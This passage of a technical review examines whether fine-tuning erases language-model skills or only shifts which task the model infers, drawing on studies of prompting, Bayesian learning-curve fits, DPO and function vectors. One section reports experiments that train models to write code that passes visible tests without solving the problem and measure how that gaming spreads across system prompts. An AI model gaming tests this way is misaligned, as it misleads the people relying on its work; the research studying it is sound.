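If the gate gives A a weight of 1%, A's gradient is about 1% as large as B's. If it gives A 30%, A's gradient is about 43% as large. Citing the 2024 paper by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, Wu and colleagues assume that earlier training on A has biased the gate towards A. In their model, a biased gate therefore hides a skill and also directs later training into the expert for the task it is biased towards, which damages performance on that task.

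Their experiments with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published intermediate versions, fit this idea. They fine-tuned earlier versions on hard mathematics problems and added the resulting weight changes to the finished model. Changes learned by the base model, the version at the end of pretraining, worked best, followed by changes learned after supervised fine-tuning, then those learned after further training on preferences. Fine-tuning the finished model directly worked worst. A gate that becomes more biased with each stage would produce this ordering, but the experiments measured test performance, not how the network routes its inputs.

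### The assumption of separate parameters

The whole argument for sparing old skills depends on the assumption that tasks do not share parameters. If translation and labelling both use a parameter θ, its gradient is a sum over tasks:

gradient on θ = sum over tasks T of h_T × (gradient of log p(d | T))

The term for translation is still tiny, but the term for labelling has a weight close to one. The labelling term changes θ, so it can also change the French that depends on θ. A low posterior protects a task only from updates to its own private parameters.

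A transformer processes every prompt with largely the same weights and has no separate set for French. Many tasks also need the same abilities. For example, translating "Where is my parcel?" and labelling it both require the model to understand the English sentence.

Networks also store different features in overlapping form. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes this as superposition, in which a network represents features as directions in the space of its internal activity and typically spreads knowledge across many neurons. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a network can represent far more features than it has dimensions. But these directions still overlap slightly. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, where 1 means that they are identical. Features therefore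 compete for limited capacity, and changing one can disturb others.

How much forgetting this causes is uncertain. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) treats it as an open question whether overlapping features are more prone to forgetting than separate ones.

Fine-tuning works very differently in a model with no separate tasks. Zhang, Yang and Bergemann (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning*, represent what a language model has learned as a single estimate of a list of weights, together with its uncertainty about them. Fine-tuning re-estimates the weights from the new data, with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained values. Because there is no task prior to shift, any change from fine-tuning is a change to the knowledge itself. Demonstrations can correct the estimate only in directions where the pretrained model is uncertain. The paper is about when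 customers should pay for fine-tuning, not about forgetting, but its model implies that fine-tuning could damage a skill in a way that no prompt repairs.

There is some direct evidence that fine-tuning affects the circuits behind older skills, meaning the parts of a network that work together to produce a behaviour. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Models learned the new task faster with supervised fine-tuning, but it disrupted their original circuits more and caused more forgetting. This disruption is hard to reconcile with old and new skills using fully separate parameters, although the task prior could have shifted at the same time.

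## Which prompts should bring a lost skill back, and do they?

If fine-tuning has only changed which task a model infers, the right prompt should bring a lost skill back. But a prompt that changes the inferred task can also make that task harder to do, which matters because accuracy is roughly a product:

accuracy ≈ task posterior × competence

Both factors depend on the prompt. Suppose the delivery company's employee writes the translation request in Italian. No customer message in the fine-tuning data was in Italian, so the posterior for translation rises from 0.05 to 0.6. The model is worse at Italian than at English, so its competence falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but accuracy still rises from 0.04 to 0.36.

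Before fine-tuning, switching to the Italian version would have lowered accuracy. If the posterior rose from 0.9 to 0.95, accuracy would fall from 0.72 to 0.57, and even a posterior of 1 would give only 0.60. A rewording raises accuracy only if it raises the posterior by a larger factor than it lowers competence. Here competence falls by a factor of 1.33, so the Italian version can't help a model whose posterior is already above 0.75.

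An easy control is to try every rewording on the original model as well. If task inference explains the loss, the rewording should help the fine-tuned model much more than the original, and may even hurt the original. If both improve equally, the rewording is just a better prompt, and the result is not evidence about forgetting.

### Four predictions

Translation performance should fall most on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. Suppose again that fine-tuning lowers the prior odds of translation against labelling from 1:4 to 1:10,000. If "Where is my parcel?" is nine times as probable in a translation request as in a customer message, the posterior probability of translation falls from 69% to 0.09%. If "The cat is asleep" is 100,000 times as probable in a translation request, the posterior falls only from almost 100% to 91%. Equal losses on both kinds of prompt would be evidence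 against this account.

Overwriting could produce a similar pattern, because skills close to the fine-tuned one probably use many of the same weights. A sharper test varies the form of the prompt but not the skill, for example by asking for the same translation in the layout of a customer message and in a different layout.

Changing surface features that a prompt shares with the fine-tuning data, such as language, layout or opening line, should also help bring the skill back. This holds only if those features distinguish the fine-tuning data from other text and the skill survives the change. The prediction fails if the fine-tuned model still performs the fine-tuned task after such a change, while the original model does well on the same prompt.

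Naming or demonstrating the task should help because "Translate into French" is far more probable in a translation request than in a customer message. But if every fine-tuning prompt contained that same instruction, repeating it won't point to a different task, because the instruction is now typical of fine-tuning prompts too. Otherwise, it would count against the prediction if clear instructions and long lists of demonstrations changed nothing, or if few-shot scores fell further than zero-shot ones.

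Where fine-tuning has damaged competence, no prompt should help much, since accuracy can't exceed competence. Testing this requires a separate measure of what knowledge the model still contains, because one failed prompt doesn't rule out a better one. The prediction would be wrong if that measure showed the knowledge was gone but a prompt restored the skill without supplying the answer. In transformers trained on an artificial grammar, Luo and colleagues found that internal representations deteriorate only after much longer fine-tuning, so a prompt that works early in fine-tuning might stop working later.

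### Prompts that look like the fine-tuning data

Palit and colleagues credit Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan with recovering lost skills. Most later studies of reworded or reformatted prompts had other aims, but several are relevant to the predictions.

Tang and colleagues tested eight publicly available models fine-tuned on mathematical reasoning in English. One test, IFEval, consists of general requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a required length or keyword, and another, MathIF, adds similar constraints to mathematics problems. The share of prompts on which the models met every constraint fell from 71.3% before fine-tuning to 52.7% afterwards on IFEval, and from 50.1% to 21.3% on MathIF. The models kept about 74% of their original score on general requests but only 43% on mathematics problems, which look more like their training data.

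Their math accuracy on MathIF rose at the same time, from 40.6% to 65.0%. One problem required the remainder of a polynomial division, written without capital letters. The fine-tuned model found the right remainder but called it R, while the original model used only lower case but got the remainder wrong.

Eight models fine-tuned on coding don't show the same pattern. They kept 60% of their original IFEval score and 61% of their score on coding problems that asked for exactly three lines of comments. The constraints also differ between tests, so the results for mathematics only weakly support the prediction that similar prompts lose most.

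The nutrition models are a more extreme case. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned them on 40,000 English descriptions of meals, all placed in the same English template. The template begins by giving the model the role of a nutrition estimation assistant, and it includes lengthy rules and an output format. To test the models on requests unrelated to food, the researchers put IFEval prompts in the slot for the meal. Almost all the text in the test prompts was therefore identical to the text in the training prompts.

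In this setting, the three models recognised on average only 22.6% of non-food requests. The worst affected, Qwen3-8B, recognised 10.7%, down from 99.6%. The template includes an instruction to flag irrelevant input and not to invent a meal, but although this instruction was present throughout training, the models never had to act on it. Task inference predicts a large loss here. To find out how much of the loss comes from the template, researchers would have to give the same models the same requests without the template.

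### Why a foreign-language meal did not free the model

Tang and colleagues also tested the nutrition models on 2,018 meal descriptions in languages other than English. The original models responded in the language of the description 77.3% of the time, and the fine-tuned models did so 1.9% of the time. This seems to contradict the prediction about surface features, because language was an obvious feature of the fine-tuning data and changing it did not restore the old behaviour.

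The English template accounts for part of this. The foreign words filled only one slot in a long prompt that otherwise matched the training data exactly, so they may have provided little evidence against the usual English answer. The template includes an instruction to write the explanation in the language of the description, but in training the answer that followed was always in English. By the reasoning above, the instruction could no longer do much to steer the model towards another language.

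The models also identified the task correctly. The descriptions were still of meals, and the models estimated nutrition better than the original models did, although they explained their estimates in the wrong language. Their average error on foreign-language descriptions was 59.6, compared with 85.6 for the original models. This average combines errors in grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein with errors in kilocalories.

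A shift in the task prior does not easily explain that. Two rules the models could have followed are to always explain in English and to explain in the language of the description. Every training description was in English, so both rules predict the training answers equally well. Under Bayes' theorem, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well leaves the odds between them unchanged. The original models mostly followed the second rule, so they should still mostly follow it after fine-tuning.

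A more direct explanation is that training made particular English words extremely probable. Tang and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned models tended to write "contributes" after the name of a food, whatever the language of the description. They averaged the next-token probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models with equal weights. On samples of 100 foreign-language descriptions, the averaged models kept to the right language in only 11% to 36% of cases, compared with 66% to 96% for the originals. If the fine-tuned model gives "contributes" a probability of 99%, the average is at least 49.5%, and another word can be more probable only if the original model gives that word a probability close to 100%. In terms of the formula, this looks more like a change in how the model performs the nutrition task than a misread task.

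The size of the fall is uncertain because the scoring was crude. Tang and colleagues counted a reply as English if it contained phrases such as "contributes about", so an English reply from the original model that used other words would not have been counted as English. They used the same check for non-food requests, treating such phrases as a sign of an invented meal.

A clearer test would translate the template along with the description. One test of the mathematics models comes somewhat closer to this, because it uses whole problems translated into ten languages. The share of answers introduced by the word for "answer" in the right language fell from 90.6% to 50.2%, a much smaller drop than in the nutrition models. But the models, training data and scoring all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the template.

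Giving the fine-tuned models their own answers back, with instructions to correct errors, didn't help. They kept to the right language in 1.3% of cases and recognised 17.9% of non-food requests. When the original model wrote the final reply, the language rate recovered to 73.7%. Tang and colleagues derive a bound for using the original model in this way. If the added answer and instructions reduce the posterior of each domain by at most a fraction δ, the error on other domains rises by at most −ln(1 − δ), or about 0.105 when δ is 10%. The bound assumes that the added text does little to mislead the original model, and it does not apply to prompts for the fine-tuned model.

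### Which surface features matter

The template suggests that changing one feature achieves little if the rest of the prompt still points to the fine-tuned task. How distinctive the feature was to begin with also matters. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours, including mentioning goblins in answers to ordinary questions and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. Each model learned one behaviour under one of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They then tested each model under the system prompt it was trained with and under others.

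Some behaviours learned under one system prompt appear almost as often under others. After Llama learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 60.1% of answers with that system prompt and in 50.5% with others. Qwen learned to game coding tests under the same prompt, and did so 69.0% of the time with it and 69.5% without it. When training used three other system prompts, however, goblins appeared on average in 63.8% of answers with the training prompt and in 0.4% with different ones.

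To predict how far a behaviour would spread, Zhao and colleagues measured the models' internal states before fine-tuning. They averaged the states over 10,000 web texts under each system prompt and compared the result with the average without a system prompt. The further apart the two averages were, the less the behaviour tended to spread beyond its training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

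Task inference may explain this result. "You are a helpful assistant" could precede almost any request, so its presence or absence is poor evidence of whether the answer should mention goblins. A prompt that casts the model as an amnesiac piecing together its identity is rare, so the model can use it as a sign that the trained behaviour is expected. Changing a surface feature of the prompt should therefore help recover a lost skill only if that feature was unusual enough to distinguish the fine-tuning data.

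Zhao and colleagues instead propose that a shared default persona influences the model's behaviour under every system prompt, and that training under an ordinary prompt alters this shared part. To test this, they first trained Qwen to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. When the model then learned to game coding tests under the mentor prompt, the behaviour spread completely to other prompts, with the gap between the training prompt and the others falling from 18.5 percentage points to −0.1. This is good evidence that similarity to the default affects how far a behaviour spreads, but it fits both explanations, because the extra training also made the mentor prompt less distinctive.

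The study measured new behaviours, not lost skills, but its results bear on whether new training must disturb everything that shares its weights. The researchers again trained Qwen to mention goblins under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", this time adding a penalty for changing the model's answers when there was no system prompt. The model then mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under the training prompt and 4.5% under other prompts, whereas the figures without the penalty were 56.0% and 39.4%. The same network could therefore learn the behaviour and largely confine it to one kind of prompt.

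### Telling the model what to do

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* provides the clearest test of whether naming a task brings the skill back. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to write its reasoning in Greek, then gave it 1,000 Greek questions with an instruction to reason in English. It followed the instruction on none of them, and 98.7% of its reasoning was in Greek. Before fine-tuning, the model followed the same instruction every time, although without the instruction only 4.2% of its reasoning on Greek questions was purely English.

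The fine-tuned model could still reason in English. On 1,900 questions written in English, with no instruction about language, 99.3% of its reasoning was in English. Putting the question in English brought the skill back, as the account predicts, but naming the skill did not.

A shift in the prior alone does not explain this well, because the shift would have to be large enough to override an explicit instruction yet small enough for an English question to overcome. A change in the prompt likelihoods fits better. If the reasoning in the training answers is always in one language, an instruction about language does not help predict them, and the network can learn to ignore it. The language of the question could keep its influence from earlier training.

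The training method doesn't reliably predict what a model learns to ignore. OpenAI's Gpt-OSS-20B, fine-tuned in the same way, still followed the instruction to reason in English 95% of the time. The researchers later trained four models on matched pairs, with each problem and its reasoning in both Greek and English. All four then reasoned in English when the question was in English. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, Gpt-OSS complied in 62.5% of cases, Qwen in 44.8%, and two Nemotron models from Nvidia in none. When told to reason in Greek about an English question, all four complied at least 83.7% of the time.

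The study did not include worked examples, which can provide more evidence about the task than an instruction can. Other experiments have directly measured the effect of such examples after fine-tuning.

### Right answers in the wrong form

Instructions about the form of an answer can fail too. In *SEFE*, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images and learn several tasks in turn. A model that has learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter may start answering them with words, or with the coordinates of a box in the image, because a later task required such answers, even though the prompt asks for the letter. The researchers call this "superficial forgetting".

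In one comparison, a model scored 2.95% on multiple-choice science questions after ordinary fine-tuning on eight tasks. A model that knew no science but still picked one of the four options would score about 25%. A score so far below chance suggests that most of the answers were unusable, so it is weak evidence of how much science the model had lost.

Chen and colleagues contrast this with "essential forgetting", in which the answer has the right form but is wrong. They treat it as true loss of knowledge, but suppression can also produce such answers, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with fictitious people.

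Their remedy changes the training data instead of the prompt. They converted 10% of each task's examples into four other question formats, which greatly reduced superficial forgetting. This supports the idea that models tie a way of answering to the fine-tuning data when every example has the same form. It doesn't show whether a different prompt could have restored the lost skill in a model already fine-tuned on a single format.

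Demonstrations of the right format don't always restore such a model's lost skill either. In *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with numerical answers while deliberately making its own answers to multiple-choice science questions less probable. They then tested it on other multiple-choice questions, using a prompt with three worked examples, each ending in a letter. When asked about the emotional tone of a film review, the model reasoned sensibly that the review was negative, but gave its final answer as a subtraction that came to 2.

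The model evidently understood the question, so it failed at the last step. The researchers suggest that it had learned to tell the two training tasks apart by their most superficial difference, the form of the answer. This explanation is close to task inference, but three demonstrations should have made the intended form clear. The training also directly discouraged answers that end in a letter, unlike ordinary fine-tuning. The evidence is a few example outputs, with no count of how often demonstrations failed.

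Changing the format can make an apparent loss disappear, as it did for the 3-point commonsense deficit in the Greek study. When the researchers asked 300 of the questions again and requested only the letter, without lengthy reasoning, the deficit became a 1.7-point lead. That lead is not evidence of improvement, because it is smaller than the sampling error on 300 questions, and changing only the random seed when retraining one of the models shifted its overall score by up to 7.7 points.

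The same change of prompt can also make a model worse at the task. On logic questions, even the original model's accuracy fell to 29.6% when it was asked for the letter alone, below the 33% expected from guessing. Those questions need intermediate steps, and the short format leaves no room for them. A researcher who used this prompt to look for lost logical ability would see every model fail, whether or not fine-tuning had damaged that ability.

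Gpt-OSS had a different problem with format. Its prompts asked for a final line stating the answer, and after fine-tuning on matched pairs it left this line out of 70% of its replies to Greek questions. It scored 74.6% on mathematics, compared with 90.7% for the original model, but 92.2% among the replies that included the line. That higher score may partly reflect the model finishing easier problems more reliably, but most of the apparent loss probably came from the missing line.

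To correct the habit, the researchers trained on the same data plus 2% extra examples that gave the answer line without any reasoning. The line was then missing from only 26% of replies. Scores also recovered on a separate set of general tests. The loss in Greek shrank from 7.3 points to 3.2, and a 7.7-point loss in English became a 1-point gain. The study attributes this recovery to format too, but the model doesn't write anything in these tests, which compare the probabilities it assigns to ready-made answers. A missing final line can't directly lower such a score, so the fine-tuning must have affected more than how the model ends its replies.

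The remaining 3.2-point loss is the study's best candidate for damaged competence. It includes a 10.1-point fall on a Greek version of MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, while scores on two commonsense tests rose. A loss concentrated in factual subjects is consistent with some knowledge having been erased, but the knowledge could also be suppressed in a way that the extra examples did not undo.

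## Does fine-tuning change the task prior or the knowledge of each task?

An in-context learning curve shows more about what fine-tuning changed than a single failed prompt does, because a lower task prior shifts the curve, while a loss of competence lowers it. Arora and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning only reweights the task priors. To test this, they derived a formula for the curve and compared its fitted parameters before and after fine-tuning.

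### A formula for the learning curve

For one demonstrated task against all the others, the formula is:

p(n) = [ρ · P^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) · Q^(Kn+1)] / [ρ · P^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) · Q^(Kn)]

Here p(n) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer after n demonstrations, and ρ is the prior of the demonstrated task. P, the in-task probability, is the probability of the correct answer under that task, and Q is its probability under the other tasks. K, the efficiency, is how much evidence the model draws from each demonstration.

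When K is 1, the numerator is the probability of n + 1 correct examples in a row and the denominator is the probability of n, so their ratio is the probability that the next example is also correct. Arora and colleagues added K because real demonstrations contain many tokens and some are more informative than others.

Some algebra makes the role of each parameter clearer:

p(n) = Q + (P − Q) × posterior of the task

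log odds of the task = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) + n × K × ln(P / Q)

With a low prior, the curve starts near Q and levels off at P. Lowering ρ shifts the curve right, lowering K flattens it, and lowering P makes it lower and flatter.

The derivation assumes that the prompt repeats one demonstration n times. Real prompts contain different demonstrations, so the formula can describe only an average curve. It can't represent the effect of reordering the demonstrations, which was large in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

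Fitting five tasks at once requires five priors, one K and 25 probabilities, one for each task's examples under each task. The data directly show at most five of these 25, which are the levels where the five curves settle. Arora and colleagues reduced the other 20 to five by assuming that each task assigns the same probability to examples from each of the other four.

### Fine-tuning on one source out of five

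They first tried the formula on networks whose true prior they knew. They trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on GINC, the artificial text generated by five equally common hidden Markov models. All the networks used about the same amount of computation, and the largest had 114 million parameters. Networks with one or two layers didn't learn from demonstrations. For the rest, the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, like the true prior, and K tended to be higher for longer demonstrations.

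The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on text from one of the five hidden Markov models. The amount of text ranged from 1% to 100% of the amount in five passes through the pretraining data. Beyond a certain amount, the fitted prior jumped to that hidden Markov model. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning before this happened.

The in-task probabilities of the other four sources also fell, so more than the prior changed. Arora and colleagues summarise their results by saying that, for smaller amounts of further training, the prior changes strongly but the knowledge of each task does not. But their conclusion also mentions harm to the knowledge of disfavoured sources.

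It is risky to extend the summary to large models because the results depended on network size. The in-task probabilities changed after about the same amount of fine-tuning in every network, but the prior took more fine-tuning to change in larger ones. If this pattern continues, the range of fine-tuning that changes only the prior gets narrower as networks grow. The pattern also depended on how the networks were pretrained. When all of them were trained for the same number of steps instead of with the same amount of computation, the small ones were undertrained and their in-task probabilities changed much faster. This made fine-tuning look more superficial in large networks than it was.

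The formula also fit the networks less well after more fine-tuning. Arora and colleagues measured the typical error of a fit as a fraction of the average probability being fitted. Averaged over network sizes, this relative error rose from 0.034 after the lightest fine-tuning to 0.111 after the heaviest. Part of the increase may be an artefact, because the measure rises when the probabilities fall. Still, the fitted values are least trustworthy for the networks that fine-tuning changed most.

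### Training on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method of further training that uses pairs of texts, one preferred and one dispreferred. It minimises

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p_new(w) / p_old(w)) − ln(p_new(l) / p_old(l))])

where w is the preferred text, l is the dispreferred one, p_old and p_new are their probabilities before and during training, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Only the difference between the two logarithms matters. Suppose the preferred text falls from 40% to 20% and the dispreferred one from 20% to 2%. The loss improves, because the preferred text is now ten times as probable as the other instead of twice, even though its own probability has halved.

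Arora and colleagues applied DPO to the GINC networks, using text from one source as preferred and text from the other four as dispreferred. The in-task probability fell for all five sources, including the preferred one. The average error of the Bayesian formula's fits to the learning curves rose from 0.054 with the least training to 0.119 with the most. Fits with non-Bayesian formulas worsened by nearly as much, so the problem was not specific to the Bayesian formula, and DPO had changed the shape of the learning curves.

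Researchers have seen the same side effect in ordinary language models. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log probability of both preferred and rejected responses fell on a test set. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) attributed such falls to pairs whose two responses are too similar, and found that the lost probability can go to responses with the opposite meaning. Similarity may also have contributed to the fall in GINC, where all five sources use the same 50 symbols.

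Supervised fine-tuning on one task produces almost no gradient for parameters used only in other tasks, which is one reason to expect old skills to survive. That reason doesn't apply to this DPO experiment, because the other tasks supplied the dispreferred texts and training therefore acted directly on those tasks. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether supervised fine-tuning preserves old skills.

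### Llama before and after post-training

To test the idea on a model of practical size, Arora and colleagues compared the pretrained Base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. The tests covered three undesirable personality traits, a set of harmful requests and two reasoning benchmarks. Instruct had a lower fitted prior for the undesirable behaviours, but with enough demonstrations the posterior for these behaviours approached 100% in both versions. They take this as further evidence that instruction training changes the prior but not the knowledge of each task.

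The rise towards 100% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fitting procedure forces P to be higher than Q. Under the formula, every demonstration then raises the posterior of the demonstrated task, which must eventually approach 100% whatever the training did. The data can only affect how many demonstrations that takes.

The other fitted values don't support the claim that only the prior changed:

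| Test | P, Base | P, Instruct | K, Base | K, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.155 | 0.064 |
| Harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Commonsense statements | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.399 | 0.222 |
| Logic questions | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.033 | 1.539 |

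The ranges for the personality tests cover the trait and its opposite. These tests consist of yes-or-no questions, so Base, at 0.53 to 0.63, was barely better than chance, while Instruct was close to certain. If these values are accurate, the further training made the model better at expressing a trait once it had inferred that it should, including traits the training was meant to discourage. This fits the idea that the training did not erase the behaviour, but it also means that competence changed. Some of the gap may arise because Base got worse towards the end of long prompts. The formula can level off but not fall, so it would fit such a decline with a lower P.

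On harmful requests, P fell from 0.85 to 0.39, but this may not reflect a loss of competence. The researchers scored compliance by the probability of one fixed opening phrase, so Instruct might comply in different words and still get a low P. The formula also fitted Instruct much worse here, with an error of 0.19 compared with 0.01 to 0.02 on the personality tests.

The comparison also covers all of Meta's post-training, so even a clear result would not show how fine-tuning on one narrow task affects the others.

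### How well the formula fits

The fitted values mean what their names suggest only if the formula is roughly right. On GINC, Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 5% of each learning curve and used it to predict the rest. Its average error was 0.0493, compared with 0.0621 for a power law, the best of three non-Bayesian alternatives.

This lead is fragile. When the fit used the first 10% of the curve, the power law was slightly better, with an average error of 0.042 against the Bayesian formula's 0.044, and it stayed slightly ahead at 20% and 50%. The lead also depended on the assumption that reduced the number of free probabilities. Without that assumption, the Bayesian formula's error in the 5% test was 0.182, higher than those of all three alternatives.

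The Bayesian formula had no advantage on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its average error was 0.1628, compared with 0.1599 for a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and assumes no task inference. The difference is small but statistically significant. Arora and colleagues conclude that a Bayesian interpretation is compatible with how language models behave, but they don't claim to have proved it.

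That interpretation of the fits is reasonable, but it weakens the comparison of Base and Instruct. If a curve without a prior describes the data equally well, a change in the fitted ρ is not strong evidence of a change inside the model.

### Why a low prior can look like lost knowledge

Even if the formula were exactly right, different combinations of ρ, P and K can produce almost the same curve. While the posterior is still small, the formula is approximately

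p(n) ≈ Q + (P − Q) × ρ / (1 − ρ) × (P / Q)^(Kn)

This part of the curve determines Q, the growth factor (P / Q)^K, and the product of P − Q and the prior odds, but not P and the prior separately. This is because halving P − Q while doubling the prior odds leaves the product the same, and a higher K can restore the growth factor to its original value.

Take two invented fits in which Q is 0.1 and each demonstration multiplies the odds by 1.5. In the "low prior" fit, P is 0.9, the prior odds are 1:1,000 and K is 0.18. In the "lost competence" fit, P is only 0.5, the prior odds are 1:500 and K is 0.25. They give these probabilities of a correct answer:

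| Demonstrations | Low prior | Lost competence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 10 | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| 15 | 34% | 29% |
| 20 | 72% | 45% |
| 30 | 90% | 50% |

With up to ten demonstrations, ordinary measurement noise would hide the difference between the two fits, which becomes obvious only as the curves level off. Yet if the model scored 90% before fine-tuning, one fit means that its skill is intact and the other that it has lost nearly half its accuracy.

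Heavy fine-tuning makes it harder to tell whether the prior or the knowledge of a task has changed. If performance stays low even when the prompt is full of demonstrations, the prior may be too low for them to overcome, or the in-task probabilities P may have collapsed. The jump in the prior on GINC and the fall in the in-task probabilities could therefore both partly describe the same flat performance curves.

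A visible plateau determines P but leaves the prior uncertain. Close to the plateau, the remaining gap depends on the product of P − Q and the odds against the task, and Q may never be visible because the curve starts well above it. An error in Q produces an error in the prior. Arora and colleagues reduced this problem by fitting several tasks together with shared priors, which roughly recovered the known answer for the pretrained GINC networks. After fine-tuning, they had no known answer to check against.

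This problem is well known in other fields. *Think before you fit* (2025), a guide to models in systems biology, calls a combination of parameters "stiff" if it strongly affects a model's behaviour and "sloppy" if it hardly does. Data determine the stiff combinations well but barely constrain the sloppy ones. In the approximation above, the product of P − Q and the prior odds is stiff, but its division into knowledge and prior is sloppy.

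Researchers have given similar warnings about the formulas that relate a language model's loss to its size and training data. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fitted five free parameters and found the uncertainty too wide to compare individual parameters reliably. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, constructed an artificial dataset on which two fits were both within 1% of the best possible fitting error, but at 300 times the training range, their estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6. Those formulas differ from this one, but a comparison of ρ before and after fine-tuning also needs the whole range of values that fit almost equally well. The values of P and K for the two Llama models come without such ranges.

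### Later tests

The formula for steering and demonstrations from Bigelow and colleagues relaxes one of these assumptions, since later demonstrations can add less evidence than earlier ones. But it also sets the probability of an answer that fits the persona equal to the posterior, which fixes competence at 100%. If fine-tuning damaged competence, the damage would therefore appear in the fit as a change in the prior or the evidence. The formula could still be a useful check for a skill that the fine-tuned model performs almost perfectly with enough demonstrations. If fine-tuning changed only the prior, the two evidence parameters, γ and α, should stay the same.

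*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for attributing apparent forgetting to the task prior. The researchers gave language models sequences of biased coin flips and found that departures from Bayes' theorem came mainly from badly calibrated priors, not from faulty updating. With enough flips, the evidence also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. But the models were estimating one quantity within a known task, and the study did not compare them before and after fine-tuning.

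Results on harder problems are less favourable. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) asked models to infer the rule of a short computer program from examples of its inputs and outputs. They compared the answers with an exact Bayesian calculation over 86 million programs. As examples accumulated, the models lost one problem they had already solved for every two they gained. The Bayesian predictor lost one for every nine it gained, and always recovered. A curve from Arora and colleagues' formula can only rise, so it would miss such losses, and averaging over many prompts would hide them.

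A different prior could explain some of this. If a Bayesian reasoner knows that the rule is deterministic, its total surprise at the correct outputs, in bits, can't exceed log2(1/prior of the true rule). In 86.7% of 23,998 runs, the models had already exceeded 10 bits, so a Bayesian explanation would have to give the true rule a prior below about 1 in 1,000. A prior that low isn't absurd when there are millions of possible programs. But "the prior was wrong" can account for a great deal of bad prediction, so it is a weak explanation unless something else determines the prior.

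Post-training may also change how strongly a model responds to evidence in the prompt, an ability that *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) calls in-context steerability. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found consistent evidence that more training pressure leads to a greater loss of steerability. If a fit allows only the prior to change, a weaker response to each demonstration would be misread as a lower prior.

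## Do a model's internal states show a misread task?

Fine-tuning can produce almost the same learning curve whether it has lowered a task's prior or damaged the skill, so another approach is to look inside the network for the inferred task. If the delivery company's model treats a translation request as a message to label, its internal states should differ from those of a model that is about to translate. Correcting those states should then make it translate into French again, with no change to the prompt or the weights.

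### Finding the task inside the network

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for that token, called a hidden state. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. A few-shot prompt ends with an input that still needs an answer, so any information about the task from the demonstrations has to reach that last position through the attention heads.

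Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, worked out which heads carry this information. For a task such as translating single words into French, their method runs as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct demonstrations, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that "dog" might stand next to the French for "house". The model now has little to infer the task from.
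3. Run the shuffled prompts again, replacing one head's output with its average from the first step. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises, and repeat this for every head.
4. Keep the heads that produce the largest rise on average across many tasks. Add up their average outputs for French translation. The sum is the function vector for that task.

They kept ten of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, an open model. Then, in prompts with no demonstrations, they added the vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the layers. Across six simple tasks, such as naming antonyms or capital cities, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. They tested only questions that the model answered correctly after ten demonstrations, so these figures measure how much of the demonstrations' effect the vector can reproduce.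 The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence saying what a word means, it gave the opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% of the time with it.

The vector seems to trigger a skill rather than perform it. Adding it in the late layers has much less effect, which suggests that the layers after the insertion point do most of the computation. Task inference requires a similar division, with one part of the network representing which task to do and another part doing it.

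If a function vector doesn't restore a lost skill, that is only weak evidence that the skill is gone, because the method has limits. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, studied closely related vectors and proposed that each acts like a single demonstration blended from those in the prompt. As they predicted, one vector could not represent more complex mappings from inputs to outputs. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to trigger tasks in Google's Gemma 3 models when prompts contained no examples.

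### Does the vector move when a model forgets?

Jiang and colleagues (2025) treated a model's function vector as the hidden task variable, θ. As in the mixture formula, the model's output then depends on the task posterior, P(θ | x), and on P(y | x, θ), the probability of each answer once a task is active. They argue that fine-tuning mostly changes the task posterior.

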